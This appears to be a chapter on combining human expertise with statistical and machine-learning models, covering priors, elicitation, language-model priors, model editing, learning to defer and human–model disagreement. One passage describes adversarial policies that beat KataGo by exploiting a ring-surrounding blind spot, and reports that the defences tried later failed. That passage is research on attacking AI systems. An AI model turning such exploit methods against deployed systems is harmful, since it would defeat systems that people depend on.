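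With few patients, the mixture shifts weight away from the prior more slowly. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) uses a trial of the drug secukinumab that took its prior for the placebo group from eight earlier trials. Those trials had 179 placebo patients, but the prior was Beta(11, 32), worth only 43 patients, because the method allows for differences between trials. In the actual trial, one of six placebo patients responded, the most likely result under the prior. The paper also considers a hypothetical result in which four of the six responded, which has a probability of 0.043 under the prior and 0.143 under a uniform one. With the same 80:20 split as for the surgeons, the earlier trials would keep about 55% of the weight, because six patients are too few to show whether those trials were misleading. The estimate would be 45%, against 31% from the plain update.

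### Wrong belief or corrupt data?

The mixture protects the hospital from a wrong prior by relying on the data, which is a mistake if the data are wrong. Suppose the laboratory had started to record every positive swab as an infection, and 20 of the 30 recorded infections were harmless skin bacteria. The true rate would then be 10%, as the surgeons thought. The mixture would still give 30%, which is further from the true rate than the 20% from the plain update.

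The count of 30 can't distinguish the two explanations. Theimer notes that a low value on Box's check may come from a bad prior or a bad model of how the data arose, and that the check doesn't show how to fix the problem.

Evans and Moshonov therefore want analysts to test the model of the data first. Analysts can do this with information that the total leaves out, such as the order in which the infections occurred. If every patient had the same risk, the 30 infections should be spread fairly evenly over time, whatever that risk was and whatever the surgeons believed. Suppose that 5 occurred among the first 50 patients and 25 among the last 50. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 50,000, so something almost certainly changed partway through. The cause could be the laboratory's procedure or a real outbreak, and someone has to investigate which.

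Errors that occur at a steady rate leave no such trace. This test also would not have exposed the asthma pattern, because the records were accurate and the problem was how the hospital wanted to use them.

Evans and Moshonov point out that enough data will outweigh a wrong prior but won't fix a wrong model of the data. If the laboratory kept miscounting, data from 10,000 patients would make the hospital very sure of the wrong answer.

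The analyst could add a third component to the mixture for the possibility of bad records. She would then have to specify how likely bad records are and what they would look like, so she would need to ask someone who knows the laboratory.

### Getting a number out of an expert

An analyst has to turn what surgeons say about a risk into a distribution, such as Beta(10, 90), a process called *elicitation*. She might ask the surgeons for a best guess and a range they would be surprised to see the risk fall outside, then find the distribution that fits their answers.

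betanalpha's *Principled Bayesian Workflow* recommends treating the result as a rough draft. The analyst works out what the draft implies and asks the experts whether it surprises them. Beta(10, 90), for example, implies only about a 1 in 40 chance of seeing 20 or more infections in the next 100 patients. A surgeon who hears this and replies that she has known years like that has just told the analyst that the prior is too narrow. It is much better to learn this before the data come in.

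Some experts' stated ranges also deserve more trust than others'. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft, developed a method in the 1980s and 1990s to test those ranges. Each expert answers the questions of interest along with some "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For every question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

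The method first scores statistical accuracy, meaning how well the true answers fit the probabilities the expert stated. If only 4 of 10 true answers fall inside her 90% ranges, she is badly overconfident, since someone whose ranges were accurate would do that poorly only about once in 7,000 times. (Cooke's actual test also accounts for which side of her median each answer falls on.) This is much the same reasoning as Box's check, applied to a person. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving enormous ones. Her weight is the product of the two scores, but an expert whose accuracy is too low gets no weight.

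Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who answer seed questions accurately, whereas a committee might favour seniority. Its weakness is that an expert may do well on seed questions by recalling published infection rates, yet be poor at predicting what will happen with a new operation. Critics such as the decision analyst Robert Clemen have also questioned how much the method outperforms equal weighting on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

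### Asking a language model instead

*LLM-Prior* (2025) notes that eliciting priors from experts is slow, hard to repeat and open to the experts' biases. It proposes getting priors instead from language models, which have been trained on much of what the experts have read.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested the idea on small datasets. They described each prediction problem to Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and asked it to guess the weight of each input in a linear formula and say how uncertain each guess was. They then fitted the formula to as few as 20 examples, using the guesses as the prior.

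On New York housing data from 2026, too recent for the model to have memorised, the prior reduced the typical prediction error by about 6% compared with the best standard method. With 50 examples, the reduction was about 2%. The prior helped slightly on two of the other three main benchmarks and increased the average error on the third. It helped on six of 18 further problems and hurt on four.

The guesses did draw on knowledge about the inputs. When Zou and Liu replaced the input names with labels such as "feature 1", Claude gave the same noncommittal prior every time.

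The models' statements about their own uncertainty were much less useful. Zou and Liu cite work by Hobor and colleagues in which eleven language models gave ranges that were meant to contain the truth 95% of the time. The ranges did so only 9% to 44% of the time. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found that the priors the models rated with more confidence were often worse than their vaguer ones.

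Asking the models again doesn't help much. Almost all the error was shared across repeated answers, reworded questions and even the two companies' models, with correlations above 0.9, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. Much of the shared error arose because the formula needs the effect of each input with the others held fixed, while the models tended to give the effect of each input alone. For instance, homes with more rooms sell for more because they tend to be bigger, but an extra room in a home of the same size may add little to the price.

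Counting repeated answers as independent evidence gives the prior too much weight. Suppose a language model estimates a 10% infection rate, as the surgeons did, and its answer is weighted like data from 100 patients. If an analyst asks it 20 times and adds up the results, the prior carries the weight of 2,000 patients, and the hospital's 30 infections in 100 patients raise the estimate only to 11%. Treating human experts as independent causes a milder form of the same problem when they trained at the same hospitals and read the same journals.

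Zou and Liu use the model's best guess but set its weight from the data. This cut the harm from a wrong guess, measured against a standard weak prior, to about a quarter. They also tried a rule that either accepted or rejected the guess, but the rule accepted a harmful one. A mixture weighted by the evidence, like the surgeons' mixture, was safer.

### Constraints and hand-drawn curves

Experts often know the direction of an effect but not its size. An expert may be sure that, other things being equal, a faster-than-normal breathing rate never makes sepsis less likely. Developers can build this into a model as a *monotonicity constraint*, which forces the predicted risk to rise or stay level as the input rises.

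Suppose the raw risks in four rising bands of breathing rate are 8%, 12%, 10% and 15%, with the same number of patients in each. The dip in the third band violates the constraint that risk must not fall as breathing rate rises. The usual correction, isotonic regression, averages the second and third bands, which gives 8%, 11%, 11% and 15%. It changes the curve as little as possible and removes bumps that come from chance in small groups.

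The constraint does harm if the expert is wrong about the direction. An expert who remembers that fever is a sign of sepsis might require the predicted risk to rise with temperature across the whole range. But an abnormally low temperature is also a danger sign, and the constraint would stop the model from learning this, however clearly the data showed it.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) went further in *Interpretability, Then What?* and let physicians redraw a model's curves by hand. They used the same readable kind of model that Caruana's team had fitted to the pneumonia data. It has a separate curve for each input, adds up their values and converts the sum into a probability, so an editor can change the curve for age without changing the one for blood pressure.

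Two features of the age curve worried the physicians. The predicted risk jumped by nearly five percentage points between ages 86 and 87, and after 100 it fell to about the level of someone 30 years younger. People who live that long may be unusually robust, or the few centenarians in the data may have been lucky. The physicians didn't want to deny care to very old people on such evidence, so the team smoothed the jump and gave centenarians the same risk as slightly younger patients. They also removed the effect of asthma, which left asthmatics with an average risk. Wang and colleagues call that edit conservative, since the true risk without prompt care may be higher.

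Levelling the curve for centenarians reduced the model's accuracy by 0.0004. The edit affected only 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, and it made the model wrong about two more of them. An edit that affects so few people can hardly change the overall accuracy, whether it is right or wrong. For asthma, accuracy on hospital patients can't show whether an edit is right, since a correct edit would lower it.

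A physician's edit to a second model, for sepsis in children, also reflected a value judgement. Very low blood pressure readings were rare and mostly errors, but the physician raised the predicted risk for them because they preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, since false alarms do more harm there. The preference is sensible, but the risk score is an awkward place for it. The raised score no longer estimates how often such patients have sepsis, and a doctor who adds her own safety margin will count the caution twice. The hospital could instead leave the estimate unchanged and sound the alarm at a lower score.

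Wang and colleagues saw the same mixture of motives when seven data scientists tried the tool on a lending model. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay a loan than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway, and one explained that the model shouldn't punish people for having no debt. That change may be good policy, but it doesn't correct a factual error. Another participant worried that such a tool would let anyone add whatever relationship they liked.

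The tool records every edit with a reason and lets people undo it, so a later reader can at least tell what the model learned from data and what someone changed by hand.

### Telling a network what to ignore

Neural networks for images have no curves to redraw, but an expert can mark the parts of an image that shouldn't matter, such as ink around a mole. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks to minimise

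prediction error + λ × (sensitivity to the marked parts)²,

where sensitivity is how much the output changes when those parts change slightly, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. With λ at zero, the network uses whatever predicts the answer. With a large λ, it has to find other evidence.

This kind of penalty suits shortcuts that someone has noticed and can point to. It does little about the signs of race or hospital that networks pick up in X-rays, because those may be spread over the whole image. The expert may also mark something to be ignored that in fact matters. If radiologists had marked every part of the knee that their grading scale leaves out, Pierson's network might never have found the pain that the scale fails to explain. These mistakes are hard to notice, because a network that has learned to ignore a region won't produce the surprising predictions that might have led someone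 to look there.

### The case for starting from almost nothing

All these methods assume that human knowledge is worth adding. The best-known evidence against this comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random moves, and learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

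They also trained a similar network on human experts' games. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but was worse at winning. Judging the networks by how well they matched experts' moves would therefore have ranked the weaker player higher.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argues in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept trying to build human knowledge into their systems. He says this helped at first, but general methods that could use more and more computing power eventually did better, and the built-in knowledge hindered those methods.

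The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people still put a lot of knowledge into these systems, for example by designing image networks that recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules, and its training used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its mirror image. But this kind of knowledge has no exceptions, unlike a surgeon's estimate or a proverb about good play.

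The greater difficulty in applying the lesson to medicine is that outcomes are limited. AlphaGo Zero could play another game whenever it needed one, and the rules determined the winner. The pneumonia researchers had 14,199 patients and couldn't send any of them home just to see what would happen. Even a large dataset can contain few patients like the one being treated. A prior belief given the weight of 100 patients would count for less than 1% of an estimate based on all 14,199, but more than three quarters of one based on the 28 centenarians in Wang's sample.

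Unlimited self-play still left gaps in what KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, had learned. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games without being good at Go in general. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

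A competent human player can see that the ring is in trouble. KataGo had learned from games against copies of itself, which rarely produced such positions. The outcomes of those games were all correct, but KataGo's own play determined which positions it had outcomes for, much as doctors' habits determine which patients have test results.

Adding the missing knowledge afterwards has proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, including training on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three.

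## In a single disagreement, whose answer should be used?

The Go program KataGo is far stronger than any amateur, but if the two disagree about a large ring of stones, the amateur may well be right. To settle a single disagreement, we need to know how often the model is right when it disagrees with the expert, which can be very different from its overall accuracy.

For yes-or-no questions, it follows from the earlier formula for the model's lead in accuracy, *D* = *d*(2*q* − 1), where *d* is the share of cases in which the two disagree and *q* is the share of those disagreements in which the model is right. Rearranging gives

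*q* = ½ × (1 + *D*/*d*).

A hospital can count *d* without knowing any outcomes, but it needs outcomes to work out *D*.

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients, an expert is right for 80%, and their errors are independent. Only the expert is wrong for 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of patients, and only the model is wrong for 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so they disagree on 26%. The model is right in 0.18/0.26 = 69% of these disagreements. The expert is right in the other 31%, although she makes twice as many mistakes as the model overall.

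If the model and the expert tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often and the model is right in a larger share of their disagreements. If the model is 90% accurate and the expert 80%, *q* can be anywhere from 67% to 100%. When their errors are independent, a small lead in accuracy gives the model little advantage in disagreements. A model that is right 91% of the time is right in only 53% of its disagreements with an expert who is right 90% of the time.

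### Why the average can mislead

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The model flags 90% of the ill patients (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of the well ones (its *specificity*). The expert scores 80% on both. Within each group, the model's errors are independent of the expert's.

| | Ill | Well | Risk of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the patient | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Model flags, expert clears | 18 | 72 | 20% |
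| Model clears, expert flags | 8 | 162 | 5% |
| Both clear the patient | 2 | 648 | 0.3% |

The model is right in 18 + 162 = 180 of the 260 disagreements, which is the 69% from the formula. But when the model flags a patient the expert has cleared, the expert is right 80% of the time. When the model clears a patient the expert has flagged, the model is right 95% of the time. In both cases the patient is probably well, because so few patients are ill.

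Real disagreements can be lopsided too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that radiologists rejected 16% of the lung clots that an AI tool flagged but only 3% of its negative results, though follow-up scans couldn't show whether the radiologists or the tool was right.

The average can also fail for a particular group of patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients were transferred from another hospital with paper notes that the expert has read but the model wasn't given. The two disagree about 30 of these patients, and the expert is right about 25. For the other 900 patients, the model is right in 175 of 230 disagreements. Using the model's answer in every disagreement gives 180 right answers. Using the expert's answer for the transferred patients and the model's for the rest gives 200.

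Searching the records for more groups like this is risky, because a small group can favour the expert by chance. Even if the model is right in 69% of disagreements in every group, the expert will be right in at least 6 of 8 disagreements about 1 time in 77. An analyst who checks 50 separate groups of 8 has almost an even chance of finding at least one such result. A group is more convincing if someone can explain beforehand why the expert should do better in it, as with the paper notes.

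### Combining the answers

For the 90 patients whom the model flagged and the expert cleared, the table shows a 20% risk of illness when both answers are used. Using only the model's answer would put the risk at 50%, since half of the patients it flags are ill, and using only the expert's would put it below 3%.

Anyone who knows the sensitivities and specificities can get the 20% without a table. The *likelihood ratio* of an answer is how many times more often it occurs among ill patients than among well ones. A positive from the model has a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a negative from the expert has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = ¼. Before either answer, the odds of disease were 1 to 9. If the errors are independent given the truth, the odds afterwards are

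(1/9) × 9 × (1/4) = 1/4,

or one ill patient for every four well ones.

At a 20% risk, the hospital's decision should depend on the harms involved. If a cheap, safe test is worth doing whenever the risk is above 10%, this patient should get it, even though the model's prediction that she is ill is probably wrong. If a dangerous treatment is worth giving only above 40%, she shouldn't get that yet. The hospital would have skipped the test if it had used the expert's answer, and might have given her the treatment if it had used the model's.

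Combining the two answers also matters when they agree. A positive answer from the model alone means a 50% risk and one from the expert alone means 31%, but together they mean 80%. If doctors treat only above 60%, neither answer alone would lead to treatment, but the two together would. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a very rare disease to show that a model can be worth far more to a doctor than it is by itself.

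The ratio of ¼ is an average over all the patients the expert clears. If she has found a broken-leg case, her answer deserves much more weight than this average gives it, and if she is guessing, it deserves less. A hospital that records her confidence or her reason can estimate a separate ratio for each kind of answer.

### When both have used the same evidence

The multiplication gives the wrong risk if the expert and the model rely on the same evidence. In an extreme case, the expert looks at the same blood test as the model and reaches the same answer, except for random slips in one case out of eight. Her sensitivity and specificity are still 80%, and the model's are still 90%, but her answer adds no information to the model's. When she clears a patient whom the model has flagged, she has slipped, and the patient's risk stays at 50%. Someone who assumed independent errors would still calculate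 20%. When both flag a patient, the same mistake gives 80% instead of 50%.

Most real cases fall between full independence and a copy. The safest way to allow for this is to count outcomes for each pair of answers, as in the table, and use those counts directly. But because of selective labels, the records often have no outcome for patients whom the model flags and the doctor clears. Without records of how the two sets of answers go together, there may be no safe way to combine them. Amin and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that nobody can then guarantee a combination better than either source's calibrated predictions, except under restrictive conditions.

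People often treat overlapping sources as if they were independent, which economists call *correlation neglect*. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists made this mistake and also gave an AI's predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' readings.

In Amin and colleagues' theoretical model of correlation neglect, the benefit of showing someone a prediction is the value of its new information minus the harm from combining it badly. If little of the information overlaps, even a person who neglects correlation gains from seeing the prediction. With moderate overlap, a weak model makes her decisions worse, so it is better to hide its output until the model improves. With heavy overlap, working with the model's help is never the best option, and she should work alone until the model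 is strong enough to replace her. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds similar zones of help, harm and replacement when the person's trust in the AI also varies.

In Amin's analysis, a model that keeps improving will eventually perform better alone than with a person who never gets better at using it. This result assumes that people don't learn, so it supports teaching them to use the model at least as much as it supports replacing them.

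### What philosophers say about disagreement

Philosophers usually start with two *peers*, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. On the *equal weight* view, each should give the other's answer as much weight as her own. In *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007), David Christensen describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither should be much more confident in her own figure than in her friend's. Neither can argue that her friend must have made a mistake, because her only evidence of one is her own calculation, which is what they disagree about.

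Adam Elga's version of the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), also covers people who aren't equals. On this view, your confidence in your own answer should match how likely you would have thought you were to be right, before working through the case, if you had known that the two of you would disagree in these circumstances. For the expert in the example, that is 31% if she knows only that she and the model disagree, and 80% if she also knows that she cleared a patient the model flagged. The name "equal weight" is therefore misleading when the two sides aren't equally accurate.

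Elga's rule works for a model that can't give reasons, because the rule requires only a track record, and a model may have a better-documented track record than most doctors. The circumstances of a disagreement can also include what each side has seen. Adam Hart, the nurse in Henderson, had seen a dialysis catheter. If he knew the alert system had no information about it, he had good grounds to trust his own judgement without assuming he was generally better than the system.

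Christensen allows an exception for absurd answers. If the friend's figure were $450 each, more than the whole bill, one could dismiss it. A physician can likewise ignore a system that gives a man a high risk of dying in childbirth. But she should be careful about calling an answer absurd. The idea that asthma protects people with pneumonia sounds absurd, but it accurately described the hospital's patients.

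Thomas Kelly objects that giving both opinions equal weight neglects the evidence itself. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), he argues that if one of two people has weighed the evidence correctly, she may keep her conclusion, and the disagreement alone gives her little reason to change it. In later work, he gives the other person's opinion more weight, but still treats it as only one part of the total evidence. This seems right when the evidence is decisive. For example, a doctor with a clear biopsy result shouldn't move her diagnosis halfway toward that of a model given only the scan.

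Kelly's view is harder to apply when the evidence is ambiguous, because a doctor who has misread a scan usually feels just as sure as one who has read it correctly. A colleague can point to a shadow she overlooked, which gives her something new to assess. A model that outputs only a number can't do this. She learns only that its answer differs from hers, so the model's track record is her best guide to how much weight to give that answer.

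A third position comes from the philosophy of law. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do better than deciding for themselves would. Its instructions should then replace their own reasons rather than add to them. Linda Zagzebski extended this to beliefs in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). If people have good reason to think someone is more likely than they are to reach the truth, that person's belief should *pre-empt* their own reasons.

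The argument for pre-emption resembles Dawes, Faust and Meehl's case against overriding formulas. People who weigh their own opinion against a better source's will sometimes side with themselves, and they will usually be wrong when they do. Like Elga's rule, pre-emption doesn't require an explanation of the source's answer, but it does require the source to be reliable on the question at issue. The commercial model Obermeyer studied was reliable on what patients would cost, but not on how ill they were.

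Pre-emption can also throw away useful information. In the example of 1,000 patients, following the model every time gives the right answer for 900, while calling a patient ill only if both the model and the expert flagged her gives the right answer for 954. (Calling everybody well would also be right for 900, so accuracy means little when a disease is rare.) But if the expert merely copied the model with occasional mistakes, pre-emption would lose nothing. Whether a physician should let a model's view replace her own therefore depends on whether her judgement adds information to the model's, which records can help to establish.

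### Applying these views to medical AI

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens applied this debate to medicine in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020). They argue that learned models may improve diagnosis overall while making it harder to assess how reliable any given diagnosis is, and that this uncertainty could undermine the clinician's authority. The difficulty is real. A physician who can't see a model's reasons can still ask how often it has been right when it contradicted doctors about similar patients, but hospitals rarely have that figure.

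In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" for diagnoses where an AI system provides the second opinion. If the system agrees with the physician in charge, she goes ahead. Otherwise, another human gives an opinion. This saves a lot of work and keeps people responsible for the disputed cases.

Suppose a second expert, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, sees the 260 disputed patients, and the majority wins. The three of them together are right about 928 patients. That is better than the model's 900 but worse than the 954 from the table, because two experts who agree can outvote the model even when their combined evidence is too weak to make a rare disease likely. The second expert's opinion would be more useful as evidence than as a casting vote. Among the 90 patients whom only the model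 had flagged, it separates about 29 who have a 50% risk from 61 who have a 6% risk. (If the second expert trained in the same department as the first, her errors may not be independent, and the gain would be smaller.)

In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald argues that an AI system can be an authority even though it has no beliefs or intentions to pass on. For the physician, its authority depends on how accurate its outputs are. But a system's outputs can deserve belief without the system having the right to make the decision.

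### Testing whether experts add anything

Comparing accuracies won't show whether experts add information. A doctor may notice something important that the model can't see and still do worse overall, because she uses the rest of the evidence badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that separates the two questions. In their notation, *X* is what the model can see, *Y* is the outcome and *Ŷ* is the expert's judgement. If the expert has nothing to add, then

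*Y* and *Ŷ* are independent given *X*.

Among patients the model cannot distinguish, the expert would do no better than chance at picking out those who go on to have the bad outcome.

The test has four steps.

1. Put patients into pairs whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's mistakes in all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision she made about the other. Count the mistakes again.
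4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

If two patients have the same values of *X* and the expert has no other useful information about them, swapping her decisions for the two should be as likely to remove mistakes as to add them. If such swaps nearly always add mistakes, she must be using information that *X* leaves out.

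Alur's team applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors deciding whom to admit could use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient survived and stayed out of hospital for 30 days.

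| | Admitted | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |

The score looks at least as good as the physicians. It sent more people home and missed only slightly more of those who needed to stay. A hospital that saw only this table might conclude that its physicians should stop questioning the score.

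The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs. In most pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions made no difference, because the decisions or the outcomes were the same. Swapping would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. If the doctors had no information beyond the nine inputs, a split at least this favourable to them would occur about once in 18 billion times. With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1, too few to be convincing. An expert who fails a small test may still have private information.

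The result rules out pre-emption by any model that uses only those nine facts. It doesn't show that the doctors knew something that no computer could. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which affects the danger of a bleed, but a larger model could use that fact if it were in the record.

A more serious weakness is that the doctors' decisions can affect the outcomes, because only patients in hospital can get urgent treatment there. Suppose two patients have identical bleeds, and the one who is admitted has hers treated while the one at home stops bleeding unaided. The test would count this as evidence that the doctor could tell them apart. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't allow for such effects, but they point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment and that the data include readmissions.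 The evidence for private information is probably weaker than 42 to 2 suggests, but only a large effect could explain the whole difference.

Exact pairs are impossible when a model uses thousands of inputs, as the heart attack model did. A hospital can instead pair patients with the same predicted risk. The test then shows whether doctors add information to that model's predictions, which is what the hospital needs to know. It doesn't show which of the doctors' disagreements with the model to trust.

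### Deciding in advance who answers

All of this assumes that both the model and the expert have answered. Expert time is expensive, so many researchers work on systems that decide beforehand which of the two will handle each case. In *learning to defer*, the system leaves a case to the expert when

P(expert is right, given the inputs) ≥ P(model is right, given the inputs).

According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), total errors are lowest when each case goes to whichever of the model or the expert is more likely to be right about it. If the model gives a 95% probability that an X-ray is clear and the expert is right about 85% of such images, the model's answer should be used. If the model gives only a 60% probability, the expert's should be. The expert can be less accurate than the model overall, as long as she is more accurate on the cases she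 gets.

To estimate the expert's chance of being right, developers need past cases with both her answers and the true ones. A common method gives a neural network one output for each diagnosis and one more for "defer". Training raises the output for the true diagnosis, and also raises the "defer" output whenever the expert got that case right. The trained system defers to her if "defer" has the highest value. It can learn to defer on subgroups where she does better, such as transferred patients, as long as the inputs identify them.

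But a system that assigns each case to either the model or the expert never combines their evidence. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example like this. A patient has one of four equally common diseases. A blood test, which only the model sees, narrows them to two. The patient's story, which only the expert hears, also narrows them to two, only one of which fits the blood test. The model and the expert each have to guess between two diseases, so every way of dividing the cases between them gives 50% accuracy. If the expert told the model what she had heard, it could be right every time.

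Pugnana and colleagues propose that the system should make a new prediction using the expert's input. If she has time for only some cases, the system selects those where her input should reduce the expected error most. They tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays, with simulated experts based on real physicians' readings. When the expert supplied only a verdict of healthy or not, the method did no better than deferring to the expert. When the system received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, its accuracy was up to about five percentage points higher than with deferral. At least three physicians had read each image, so some of that gain may come from using several doctors' opinions instead of one.

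The system can also give information to the expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both the expert and what information to acquire for that expert. An expert who would otherwise be a poor choice may be the best one if given a certain test result.

Experts' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A system trained on a radiologist's average performance would send her too many cases when she is tired and too few when she is fresh. Mou and colleagues' system also learns from when a case arrives and whether the expert's recent answers were right.

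On chest X-rays, this raised the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.84. However, the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated her decline to tell the methods apart. In a separate test using real people's answers about everyday photographs, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points for three annotators, and the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning each person's usual pattern over time, and feedback on recent answers added little unless that pattern changed. The system also has its own selective labels problem, because it gets data on the expert's performance only from the cases it gives her. If it stops deferring to her when she is tired, it may not detect that she has recovered.

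Deferral can even make the expert perform worse, because it changes the mixture of cases the expert sees. Systems tend to defer the cases they find hard, which often belong to the rarer class. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred about a tenth of all the images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. Collapsed lungs were therefore roughly four to five times as common among the deferred images as in the full set.

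To see whether this affects people, the researchers asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when the mixture was even, 62% when nine in ten pictures were smooth, and 79% when only one in ten was. People did worse on whichever kind they saw most, perhaps because they expected a more even mixture and started to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers. Exploratory analysis gave this explanation some support. Experienced clinicians might react differently, and participants never found out whether their answers were right. But the results conflict with the usual assumption in learning to defer that the expert's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases the system sends her.

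### Withholding doubtful predictions

A hospital that wants clinicians to see every patient and use the model only for advice can still hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) used a second model, the *auditor*, to identify these predictions. They tried three auditors, two that flagged likely errors and one that flagged high uncertainty.

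The researchers tested the idea on emergency records from Vanderbilt in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. In the triage task, the model predicted whether a patient would die or need intensive care within a day. In the discharge task, it predicted whether a patient would return within 30 days. The clinicians' own decisions came from the records, but the researchers simulated their responses to advice. The simulated clinicians accepted only warnings that a patient was in more danger than they had thought. They always accepted these warnings for older or more complicated patients, and 20% of the time for the rest.

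The table gives the AUC for each arrangement, using the best of the three auditors.

| | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians see every prediction | Auditor hides some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

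In triage, the model was better than the clinicians, and hiding some of its predictions gave up part of the benefit. In discharge, the model was worse, and showing all of its predictions did a lot of harm. The auditor prevented most of that harm, but the clinicians would also have avoided it if they had never seen the model's predictions. Advice with an auditor beat both the clinicians and the model only at Vanderbilt, where its margin over the clinicians alone was less than 0.01. Choosing the best auditor after seeing the results also makes the method look slightly better than it is.

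An auditor is therefore most useful when nobody knows whether the model is better than the clinicians, or when this varies between patients. If a hospital already knows that its clinicians are much better at a task, it would be simpler not to give them the model's advice.

The simulation does not model how clinicians would interpret a missing prediction. Clinicians who know about the auditor might trust the remaining predictions more than they should, and then make worse mistakes when the auditor misses a bad one. They might also give less attention to a tool that shows predictions only some of the time. Brown and colleagues suggest a trial with three groups of clinicians, who would see every prediction, only those the auditor allows, or none.

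## What happens when people may override the model?

Courts and hospitals that use a learned model usually show people its output in every case and let them override it. Whether this improves decisions depends on how often people are right when they override the model.

Suppose a model and a doctor disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in 70 of them. The doctor reconsiders each case and overrides the model in 30.

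| How the doctor chooses her 30 overrides | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| She spots every mistake | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| She picks at random | 21 | 9 | 58 |
| She rejects only right answers | 30 | 0 | 40 |

If the doctor who overrides at random had accepted all of the model's answers, 70 would have been right. Instead, she rejects 21 right answers and accepts 21 wrong ones, so she overrides both too much and too little. Her override rate of 30% equals the model's error rate in these cases, so a manager who saw only that rate could mistake it for good judgement.

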